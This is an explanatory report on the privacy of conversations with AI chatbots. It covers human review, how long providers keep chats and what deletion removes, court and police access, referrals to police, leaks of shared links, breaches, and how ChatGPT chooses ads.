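The model may also perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. In one specialised test, OpenAI raised its combined accuracy score from 54% to 96% by giving it extra training on similar material. OpenAI uses its own specially trained version internally, so performance in Project Lily may be better or worse than the public figures.

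OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, that it can mask too little or too much in short texts, and that it is "not an anonymization tool". It recommends human checks in medical, legal and financial work. Many ChatGPT conversations are about these subjects, and checking them would mean that another person reads the chat.

A larger problem is that none of the filter's eight categories covers an illness, a job, a debt or a relative's diagnosis. Even if the filter worked perfectly on the woman's message, a contractor would still read about the headaches and her family, and such details can sometimes identify a person. A filter that also removed those details would leave the contractor with little to judge the reply by.

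### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does so for users who "switch the setting on", and it removes account identifiers first. But in February, Christakis found the setting already on for consumer plans. If that is still the default, many of these users may never have switched it on, since most people leave defaults alone.

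Google is more open about human review. It tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats, and warns them not to enter confidential information or anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". In February, all five services in Christakis's study reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini had such a warning in the product itself. Google can keep reviewed chats long after the user deletes them.

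Neither company is better on every count. Google gives the plainer warning but attaches the heavier penalty to opting out, while OpenAI makes opting out easy but mentions on a help page that people may read conversations. A warning has limited value to someone who came to the chatbot because they needed to discuss something confidential, since they must still either accept the risk or go without help.

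### The duty to tell users in Europe

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out part of an argument OpenAI might make, that Europeans lose little from Project Lily because the contractors don't know whose chats they are reading. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, objected that the agency had not told people that Deloitte might receive their comments.

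The Court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, before it passes anything on. As Constantin explains, the duty applies if that organisation can identify the person, even if the recipient cannot. OpenAI knows which account each conversation came from. By this reasoning, when it collected European users' chats, it had to tell them who might receive those chats, even if no contractor could work out who wrote them.

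The Court decided when the duty arises and from whose point of view to judge it, but not how prominently a chatbot company must mention its reviewers. Constantin therefore goes a little too far in writing that the ruling settled "the part that matters". The GDPR lets companies describe recipients by category, so OpenAI could argue that a reference to "service providers" covers the contractors. But the GDPR also requires this information to be easily accessible and in plain language. A notice like Gemini's would meet that standard much more clearly than a help page that OpenAI pointed to only after the story came out.

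## How long conversations are kept and what deletion removes

When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from the screen immediately, but the provider takes longer to erase its own copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok's provider normally allow themselves 30 days. Google takes about two months, and up to six months for backups. DeepSeek, Meta and Microsoft give no deadline on their pages about deletion. Some copies can be kept longer than any of these periods, mainly those that a reviewer has read or that the company has removed names from and used for training.

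### The periods that providers publish

The table below uses the providers' own consumer pages. For ChatGPT, these are OpenAI's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, current in November 2026, and its European privacy policy of 24 August. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* dates from 29 June 2026, and Google updated the accompanying questions and answers on 10 August. Google gives its deletion times on a separate, undated page that covers all its services. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* was current in July 2026.

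Grok's provider has changed its name from xAI to SpaceXSI. The Grok row combines SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* of 27 October 2026 with an older FAQ from xAI (2025). DeepSeek last updated its policy on 10 February 2026. Microsoft's page on Copilot was current in August 2026, and Meta's page on deleting chats was current in November. "Not stated" means the provider gives no period on these pages.

| Service | Saved chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Chats used for training | Chats seen by reviewers | Safety records |
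|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days | No limit stated for de-identified copies | Not stated | Longer after a ban; no limit stated |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | About 2 months; up to 6 in backups | 72 hours | No separate period stated | Up to 3 years, even after deletion | Longer where necessary; no limit stated |
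| Claude | No expiry date stated | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Not stated | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Not stated; 5 years for feedback | Flagged chats up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |
| Grok | As long as the user wishes | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSeek | As long as the account exists | Not stated | No such mode mentioned | Not stated | Not stated | As long as a violation requires; no limit stated |
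| Meta AI | Not stated | Not stated | Meta says it does not save Incognito Chats | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Copilot | 18 months by default | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A ChatGPT conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it, which for many people will mean years. OpenAI keeps archived chats on the same terms. Google and Microsoft set a default limit of 18 months, which is better for the many users who never open their settings.

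Meta is the vaguest of the seven. Its help page says that deleted chats and media disappear from the user's history, but doesn't say when Meta erases them from its servers. ConductAtlas, a site that records the terms of online platforms, quotes Meta's privacy policy as saying that the company decides how long it needs information "on a case-by-case basis". Meta could probably publish fixed periods for its main chatbot, since it already does so for Meta AI on its Quest headsets. If storage is on, it keeps voice recordings and transcripts from the headsets for up to a year, and it deletes accidental recordings within 90 days of detecting the mistake.

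Grok's rules don't quite match. The October 2026 terms make one exception to the 30-day limit, for data that the law requires SpaceXSI to keep. In 2025 xAI also exempted conversations that it had de-identified and separated from the account, or that it needed for safety or security. It is safer to assume that the longer list still applies. The new terms also give SpaceXSI an "irrevocable, perpetual" right to use what people type, so the company could keep using any copy that survived deletion. Separate terms partly govern use in Europe, where people also have a legal right to erasure. None of these rules cover Grok inside X, which has its own terms.

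### Thirty days or five years at Claude

Christakis reports that agreeing to training extends the storage of a Claude user's conversations from 30 days to five years. Anthropic announced the change in 2025 and said the longer period would "better support model development and safety improvements".

According to its July 2026 page, Anthropic takes 30 days to erase a conversation from its storage systems after the user deletes it. Chats that the user doesn't delete can stay in the account for years, even if the user has refused training. If the user allows training, Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy for up to five years in the systems that prepare training data.

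The five-year rule covers only chats that a user starts or resumes while the training setting is on. A user can easily bring an old chat under the rule without thinking about it, for example by returning to a conversation about headaches when the pain comes back.

According to Christakis, deleting a chat overrides the five-year retention period. Anthropic's wording mostly supports this. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat, but doesn't say when the copy in its training systems is removed. To keep that promise, it presumably must be able to match the copy to the deleted chat. If so, the copy is still linked in some way to its author, which helps Anthropic delete it but makes it less anonymous.

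When a Claude user turns off training, Anthropic stops using both earlier and new chats for future training, whereas OpenAI promises this only for new conversations.

Christakis recommends that the storage period not depend at all on whether a user allows training. That may be too strict, since a company has to keep a copy of a conversation for a while to train on it. But five years is a long time, and few users would guess it from a setting called "Help Improve Claude". OpenAI also links storage to training. If a user has allowed training, deleting a chat doesn't remove a copy that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account. OpenAI gives no limit for how long it keeps such copies, whereas Anthropic published its five-year figure, which is partly why it has been criticized.

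Christakis is also right about the seven years for safety scores, but that period applies only to conversations that Anthropic's automated systems flag as breaking its rules. Anthropic may keep the text of a flagged chat for two years and the scores for seven. A score is a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to fall into a forbidden category, so it reveals much less than the conversation does. However, classifiers make mistakes and might, for example, flag a novelist's murder scene. Once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether the flag was right, but the score may remain for another five years.

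### What happens after a user presses delete

Large services store copies of the same data on several machines so that a disk failure doesn't destroy it, and deletion has to reach every copy. Google explains this process in the most detail. It aims to remove a deleted item from view immediately and stops using it for personalisation. Its systems then erase the stored copies, sometimes in repeated passes. This generally takes about two months, which often includes a recovery period of up to a month in case the user deleted something by accident. Encrypted backups, which Google keeps for disaster recovery, can hold the data for up to six months.

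Neither users nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat, even during the 30-day deletion period. OpenAI gives no separate period for deleting backups of consumer chats, so the 30 days presumably covers them too.

Deleting a conversation may not delete the files attached to it. If someone uploads a blood test to ChatGPT, the app may save the PDF to a separate area called Library, and the user has to delete it there as well. Disconnecting an app such as a calendar stops ChatGPT from accessing it in future, but any data ChatGPT has already used from the app stays in the old conversation until the user deletes that too. Google warns that deleting Gemini activity doesn't remove what Gemini has already passed to other Google services or outside apps.

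Copies that reviewers have read can last much longer. Google confirms that it keeps a reviewed Gemini chat for up to three years after deletion, as Christakis reports, along with related data such as the user's language, device type and location. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and says this is why deleting the account's activity doesn't delete them.

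Removing the link between a copy and the user's account protects the user's identity from the reviewer, but it also prevents the user from having the copy deleted. The same is true of OpenAI's de-identified training data, which the company promises not to try to re-identify unless the law requires it. A company could keep a secret key that matches copies to accounts so that it could delete them later, but anyone who obtained the key could then identify the users. Removing the link is clearly the better choice for a question about a recipe, but a user might reasonably prefer deletion for a long personal story, which may identify its author even without a name.

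Deletion also doesn't affect models already trained on the conversation, and Anthropic says a deleted chat stays in training runs already under way. Deleting a conversation in the first week is therefore much more useful for keeping it out of future models than deleting it in the second year.

After deletion, OpenAI still keeps payment records and a record of each erasure request, so that it can show it complied. It may also keep content for longer if it has banned the user or if the law requires it. For example, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

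### What the chatbot still remembers

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete the memories saved from it, though users probably expect it to. After someone deletes a chat about headaches, the saved note "gets headaches" can still affect replies months later unless they delete the note too. The memory summary in the settings may not show everything there is to delete.

With Gemini, by contrast, deleting a past chat should also stop its use for personalisation, since Google tells users to delete chats for that purpose. But if the woman has asked Gemini to save an instruction, such as "remember that I get migraines", Google keeps that instruction until she removes it herself.

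Turning off personalisation makes Copilot forget its memories but leaves the conversation history in place. Microsoft doesn't explain on the same page whether deleting one conversation also removes the memories drawn from it. Meta has a separate help page for deleting remembered details, which suggests that Meta AI users also have to delete conversations and remembered details separately.

A sensible delete button would also offer to remove any memories and files that came from the conversation. Deleting memories automatically would annoy some people, because they can be useful after a chat is gone. But most users won't know that anything is left to delete, and over time the remaining data adds to the profile that a chatbot builds of a person.

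### One conversation under two sets of rules

Suppose the woman writes about her headaches on 1 January 2027 and deletes the conversation on 1 March. The table gives the last date each copy should exist if she used ChatGPT or Gemini, under the rules published in 2026.

| Copy | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| In her visible history | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| On the provider's main systems | 31 March 2027 | About 1 May 2027 |
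| In backups | No separate period stated | About 1 September 2027 |
| Copy seen by a reviewer | No period stated | About 1 March 2030 |
| De-identified or anonymised copy | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Separately saved memory or instruction | Until she deletes it | Until she deletes it |

Two of the Gemini dates in the table depend on assumptions. The first is that a reviewer read the conversation on the day she deleted it, because Google doesn't say when the three years for reviewed chats begin. The second is that the six months for backups start on the day of deletion. If they start only after Google has cleared its main systems, the last backup could remain until November.

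If nobody reviewed the conversation and she had turned training off, it is deleted sooner from ChatGPT. OpenAI should have erased everything by 31 March, five months before the last Gemini backup expires. If the conversation did go to reviewers or into training, Google at least gives an end date of March 2030 for the reviewed copy, whereas she can't work out an end date for a de-identified ChatGPT copy. Legal or security exceptions could extend these periods at either company.

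If she never deleted the conversation, Gemini's default setting would remove it around 1 July 2028, but ChatGPT would keep it for as long as she had the account.

### Temporary chats

Making a chat temporary mainly changes what the user sees. OpenAI can still keep its own copy for up to 30 days, which is normally the same limit as for an ordinary conversation that the user deletes straight away.

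Temporary chats aren't used for training and create no memories, which avoids making the copies that are hardest to delete. The user also doesn't have to remember to delete anything. For a question about a frightening symptom, a temporary chat is probably the best ordinary option ChatGPT offers, unless the user needs to return to the conversation later.

OpenAI says a temporary chat can still use existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off before starting, so past conversations may affect its answers. If the user later saves the chat, OpenAI may also save the attached files to Library.

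Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. It uses the last 24 hours of conversation as context for its replies and keeps the rest partly in case a system fails. Google also keeps chats for 72 hours when a user has turned Keep Activity off. If that user sends feedback, however, Google collects their last 24 hours of chats, including any files, and may keep what its staff review for up to three years. A person who reports one bad answer about migraines could therefore also be submitting everything else they asked that day.

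Meta's Incognito Chat has the strictest stated retention policy. Meta says it doesn't save these conversations, which would leave nothing to delete. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) describes the mode as better suited to sensitive questions than a normal AI chat, but notes that some of Meta's claims still need verification.

### Whether companies need to keep so much

European law sets no fixed retention period, so each company chooses its own and must be able to justify it. Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, a company may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Under the storage limitation principle, it may not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Providers give several justifications for the periods they choose, some much better than others.

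Convenience is a good reason to keep saved chats. A person with a long illness, for example, may want to look back at what they asked months earlier. This reason no longer applies once the user deletes a chat, except for a short period to undo a mistake. It also doesn't require keeping every chat forever by default. A service could ask after a year whether the user still wants old conversations, and Google already lets people choose an expiry date.

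Legal duties are a narrower reason to keep data. A company must keep payment records for its accounts and obey valid court orders, but neither duty is a reason to store the text of everyone's conversations in advance.

Catching abuse is the strongest reason for keeping chats that users want deleted. Somebody planning an attack could spread the questions over several days so that each looks harmless alone, and investigators would need the earlier messages to see the pattern. In 2026, Anthropic upset some business customers by keeping data from its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, even though it had agreements with several of those customers to keep nothing, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

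How long this takes is less clear. Google and OpenAI both keep temporary chats partly for safety, but Google keeps them for three days and OpenAI for 30. Google may have other ways to spot abusers, since it also runs their email and search accounts, and it keeps some security data for longer. Still, the tenfold difference suggests that OpenAI chose 30 days more because it is a convenient round number than because safety has been shown to require it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often it finds serious abuse in temporary chats more than three days old.

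Training is the weakest justification for long storage. Any conversation might be useful to some future model, so a company that accepts this reasoning could keep everything indefinitely. Stanford HAI lists long retention periods among the concerns King's team found in the developers' privacy policies. Providers mainly address this concern by de-identifying conversations, which is reasonable for those that reveal little about the user.

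Companies can design chatbots to collect less data. Before Google stores a user's location with a Gemini chat, it blurs the position to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. That is precise enough to answer a question about the weather but too broad to identify a particular house.

In one test described by Axios, Grok Build, a coding tool from Grok's provider, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times more than necessary. In July 2026 Elon Musk promised that the company would delete all the user data it had received up to then, which suggests that it didn't need much of it.

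## How stored conversations reach courts, police and strangers

Courts and police can order a provider to hand over stored conversations. Providers also report some users to the authorities without being asked. Some private chats have appeared in Google's search results through share links, and security failures have exposed others. The largest handover so far came from a copyright lawsuit unrelated to most of the people who wrote the chats.

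### The New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without paying. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would normally erase, including chats that users had deleted. She wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). This is plausible, because someone who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might well delete the conversation afterwards.

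The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and most developers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Consumers therefore lost the 30-day deletion OpenAI had promised them. The order did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or developers whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI put the extra data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

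OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. The two sides reached a deal, which Wang approved on 9 October 2025. Under the deal, OpenAI no longer had to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September. It still had to hold what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving output from certain accounts the parties had agreed on.

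OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. The range begins before the order, presumably because chats deleted in April were still waiting to be erased when the order arrived. OpenAI gave no date for erasing this data in its October update, so an American who deleted a chat in June 2025 can't assume it is gone.

The publishers also wanted to read a large sample of chats. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved their articles and hand over only those. Wang rejected the offer, and on 7 November 2025 she ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified logs in full, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She reasoned that chats with no news articles in them could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. This makes sense,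 because a sample containing only chats that involved the articles couldn't show how common such chats were.

Wang declined to reconsider on 2 December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Wang had relied on three safeguards: a sample cut down from tens of billions of logs, de-identification, and a protective order that restricts how the parties may use the material (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

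After the cut, any one conversation is very unlikely to be in the sample, but a frequent user has many. If the pool held 20 billion logs and OpenAI drew the sample at random, a user with 1,000 logs had about a 63% chance of having at least one included. As with the chats in Project Lily, removing the name from a conversation may not hide who wrote it.

### Why a chatbot is not a lawyer or a doctor

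In July 2025 Sam Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that people bring ChatGPT problems they would take to a therapist, lawyer or doctor, but without the legal privilege that covers those conversations. He said OpenAI could have to produce the chats in a lawsuit, which he called "very screwed up". He had a point, but OpenAI also stood to benefit from a privilege for chats, which would have helped it fight Wang's order at the time.

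A privilege is a right to keep a communication out of evidence even if it is relevant. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer if both keep them confidential and their purpose is to get or give legal advice. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, applied that test to communications with a chatbot, in what appeared to be the first ruling on the question in a criminal investigation.

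The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was a company executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers said he had entered information he got from them, meant to discuss the results with them and later did so. They conceded they hadn't told him to use Claude.

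Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, let the prosecutors read the documents, for three reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff thought this enough to settle the matter, because recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship" with a professional who owes duties to the client.
- The chats were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected prompts and replies, used them for training and might disclose them to others, including regulators.
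- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which itself tells users to consult a lawyer. Rakoff called this a closer question, and added that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use it.

The first reason seems the strongest, and it would apply equally to someone who treats a chatbot as a doctor or therapist. The second is less convincing, because email providers also reserve the right to disclose messages in response to legal demands, yet people email their lawyers every day without losing the privilege. The point about training is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic did not yet train on consumer chats by default under the February 2025 policy that Rakoff cites.

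In a footnote that may matter more to ordinary people than the main ruling, the court wrote that Heppner gave up the privilege over any information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude. Someone who pastes a solicitor's letter into a chatbot to have it explained in plain English could be taking the same risk.

Other courts have ruled more favorably for users under a separate rule, the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. On 10 February 2026, the same day that Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT prompts and replies of a woman who was suing without a lawyer, according to Wilson Elser's *Two Federal Courts Chart Seemingly Opposite Paths on Work Product Protection*. The Texas Business Court later agreed with the Michigan ruling and rejected the view that sharing information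 with ChatGPT necessarily forfeits this protection, as Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) explains.

These rulings conflict less than they seem to. Attorney-client privilege depends on secrecy, so telling almost any outsider can destroy it. Work-product protection usually survives disclosure unless the material reaches the opponent or becomes likely to, and a chatbot company isn't the opponent. Rakoff also denied Heppner work-product protection, but mainly because no lawyer had asked for the documents. The rulings do disagree about whether people can create work product on their own, and higher courts will probably have to decide.

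None of this helps a person who asks a chatbot about headaches and is later in a dispute over an injury or a divorce. The chat was not preparation for a lawsuit, so work-product protection wouldn't cover it. The other side can ask the user for it directly. Deleting it from the provider's servers doesn't help if there is a copy on a laptop, and the FBI didn't need Anthropic to get Heppner's chats.

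Litigants can also subpoena the company. OpenAI (2026) published instructions for serving civil subpoenas in April, and says it will tell users before disclosing anything if the law allows and it considers notice appropriate.

### What police can demand

Under a policy in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI requires American police to have a warrant or its equivalent before giving them the content of chats. A subpoena, which is easier to get, is enough for account details such as a name, an email address and payment records. OpenAI notifies the user first unless the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. Police can also ask OpenAI to freeze an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. A deleted chat may therefore survive if the request arrives in time. Police seeking the data of a user in France would normally have to go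 through Irish legal process.

The table shows how many requests the companies received. The figures in brackets are the number of requests in which the company disclosed data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives only the totals for 2026.

| Company and period | Account details | Content of chats | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
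| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |

Requests to OpenAI for the content of chats rose about elevenfold in 18 months. They are still very rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, the disclosures involved 84 accounts. The table leaves out US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for that half-year was 0 to 249, so the number could be zero or could exceed the total number of warrants.

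### What providers report without being asked

Companies initiate most reports to the authorities. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079, according to its transparency page of 23 July. Most of Anthropic's came from matching files against known illegal images, which reveals little about anyone else. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material and is more likely to make mistakes.

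Threats of violence are harder to handle because the company has to guess what somebody will do. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess automatically flagged conversations alongside surrounding chats and the user's earlier behaviour. They pass the most worrying cases to investigators, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

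OpenAI loosened its test for reporting users to the police after an earlier version failed. In June 2025 its systems flagged an account for violent content. Staff reviewed and banned the account but didn't call the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old former owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company would have reported the account under the newer test, which no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time. OpenAI also found that the killer had opened a second account after the ban. Altman apologised, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the broadcaster DW.

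OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In the previous six months, it received 146 official requests for the content of chats. The two numbers measure different things, but OpenAI's own decisions now seem to bring more users to the attention of the police than warrants do. The arguments from Stanford CIS and EFF about warrants don't cover these referrals, because they concern limits on what the state may demand, and US law lets a provider volunteer information in a life-threatening emergency.

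Some of these referrals look justified. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and described waiting for her in a car park. OpenAI told the FBI. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, although his lawyer said he had never owned the guns he boasted of.

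Rijo recounts a less clear case from Brazil. Police held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI reported chats in which he had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI passed on only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because a threat may read differently if it answers a leading question or belongs to a story the chatbot was helping to write.

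Anthropic also reports users. In October 2026, Florida deputies arrested a woman at home after the company flagged a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* explains that the company's consumer privacy policy, in force since 8 July, lets it share conversations with police on a "good faith belief" and without a court order.

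Outsiders can't tell how often AI companies are wrong to call the police about a user, though it is hard to object when the user has described a plan to kill someone. OpenAI hasn't said which countries its 200 referrals went to or how many led to charges. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing these figures. The most useful figure would be the number of referrals that police looked into and dismissed, because in each of those cases officers probably learned about somebody's private thoughts for no good reason.

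### Shared links that anyone could find

In the summer of 2025, thousands of people discovered that their ChatGPT conversations could show up in Google searches. They had used the "share" button, which puts a copy of a chat at its own web address so the user can send it to a friend. A search engine can list such a page if it finds the address and the page isn't marked to be left out of search results.

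ChatGPT's sharing window had a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note in smaller, paler type that the chat could then appear in web searches. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025, a day after press reports about it. The company's security chief called the feature a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

By then a researcher had collected almost 100,000 of these chats, as 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports. They included what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts, conversations with people trying to understand their relationships, and many requests for LinkedIn posts.

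The contents of these chats are the best evidence that many users misunderstood the "discoverable" box, since hardly anyone would knowingly let a search engine list a confidential contract. The word is vague, and someone hurrying to send a link to a sister could easily think the box had to be ticked. OpenAI could still fairly say that these users chose first to share the chat and then to tick the box.

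Grok's design was worse because pressing the share button made a conversation available to search engines, with no warning and no box to tick. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including medical and psychological questions and at least one password. The company is to blame, because those users had chosen to show a chat to somebody, not to make it public.

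Removing a page from Google doesn't remove copies saved elsewhere. In the same month, 404 Media reported that another researcher had found more than 130,000 shared chats from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other services on the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves snapshots of web pages. Deleting a shared link stops the original page from working, but the user also has to ask the Archive to take down its snapshot, and can't delete copies a researcher has saved privately.

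### Bugs and open databases

Chats can also be exposed without the user choosing to share them. On 29 January 2025 the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, which included chat histories, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. An outsider could have read the database and taken control of it. DeepSeek closed it within an hour of hearing from Wiz, but Wiz had found it so easily that its researchers doubted they were the first. It is not publicly known how long the database was open or who else, if anyone, accessed it.

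In a smaller accident at OpenAI in March 2023, a bug in open-source software showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, possibly the first message of a new one. A title alone can reveal health information, as "Headaches for three weeks" would. OpenAI said the bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

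Attackers can also steal data from a chatbot company's suppliers. In November 2025 an attacker copied records from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its site for developers. The records contained names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats.

Encryption in storage would not have prevented the ChatGPT bug, because the service itself was decrypting the data and showing it to the wrong people. Short retention is a more dependable protection, because neither an intruder nor a court can obtain a conversation the provider has already erased. A court can, however, stop a provider from erasing conversations, as Wang's order did.

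## Advertising and the profiles that conversations make possible

ChatGPT picks ads to match what a user is discussing. In the United States it can also use the user's past chats, an option OpenAI had not yet introduced in the EEA and Switzerland as of November 2026. Advertisers don't see the conversations, but they send OpenAI their own data, including lists of customers they want to reach.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

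OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. The company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone researching recipes, who might see ads for meal kits or grocery delivery.

An advertiser now supplies the ad, the page it links to and "context hints" that describe the conversations where the ad might be relevant. When someone on the Free or Go plan sends a prompt, OpenAI's ad system compares the conversation with what advertisers have supplied. A custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). The chosen ad is labelled and appears below the reply.

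In February, OpenAI said it would show the ad most relevant to the chat first. By October, its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* also listed advertisers' bids as a factor. The ad system is separate from the model that writes the reply, and by default that model has no access to the ad. Clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. But if a user presses "Ask ChatGPT" to discuss an ad, ChatGPT may refer to that conversation in later chats.

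At first, only large companies could afford to advertise on ChatGPT. The trade site PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI charged $60 per thousand views and required advertisers to commit at least $200,000. In May it dropped the minimum and let any US business buy ads through a website. By August, according to OpenAI, tens of thousands of marketers had advertised on ChatGPT.

OpenAI keeps ads out of temporary chats and out of accounts it believes belong to people under 18. It also says ads can't appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics, so the woman in Lyon should see no ad below the answer about her headaches. The rule depends on software recognising a sensitive conversation, which is easy when someone describes three weeks of headaches but harder when someone asks for a quiet hotel near a cancer hospital.

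### One question under OpenAI's European policy

Suppose the woman later asks ChatGPT to help her choose a mattress for under €500. OpenAI's European policy of 24 August 2026 lists three ways she could use the free plan. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the policy, points out that the third is easy to miss because the policy barely describes it. The help page from October explains what she would give up by choosing it.

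| Option | What OpenAI may use to choose an ad | Legal basis | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads | The current chat, past chats, ads she has viewed or hidden, information from advertisers, account and device details | Consent | Some privacy, in exchange for ads that may suit her better |
| Generic ads | The current chat, her location, the time of day, the type of device | Legitimate interests | She still sees ads, and OpenAI still uses the current chat to pick them |
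| Free use without ads | Nothing, since there is no ad | None stated | Fewer messages, and no access to some tools such as image generation |

With generic ads, she might see an ad for a bed shop that delivers in Lyon. With personalised ads, the system could also consider that she clicked on a pillow ad last week, or that she told ChatGPT in January about waking up with headaches. It might then show her an ad for an orthopaedic pillow.

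OpenAI's rule on sensitive topics may not prevent this. The rule covers the conversation that an ad appears next to, which here is about a mattress. The help page has no similar rule about which past chats can influence the choice of ad. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, states that the company does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you", which might rule this out for Americans. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising that conversations about health never affect which ads it shows.

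Generic ads in ChatGPT are less private than the name suggests, because they depend on what the user has just written. OpenAI's policy treats the current chat and the user's location as personal data that need a legal basis. These are contextual ads, which Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* describes as served without reference to personal data. That description suits a newspaper, where the ad depends on an article that is the same for every reader, but not a chatbot.

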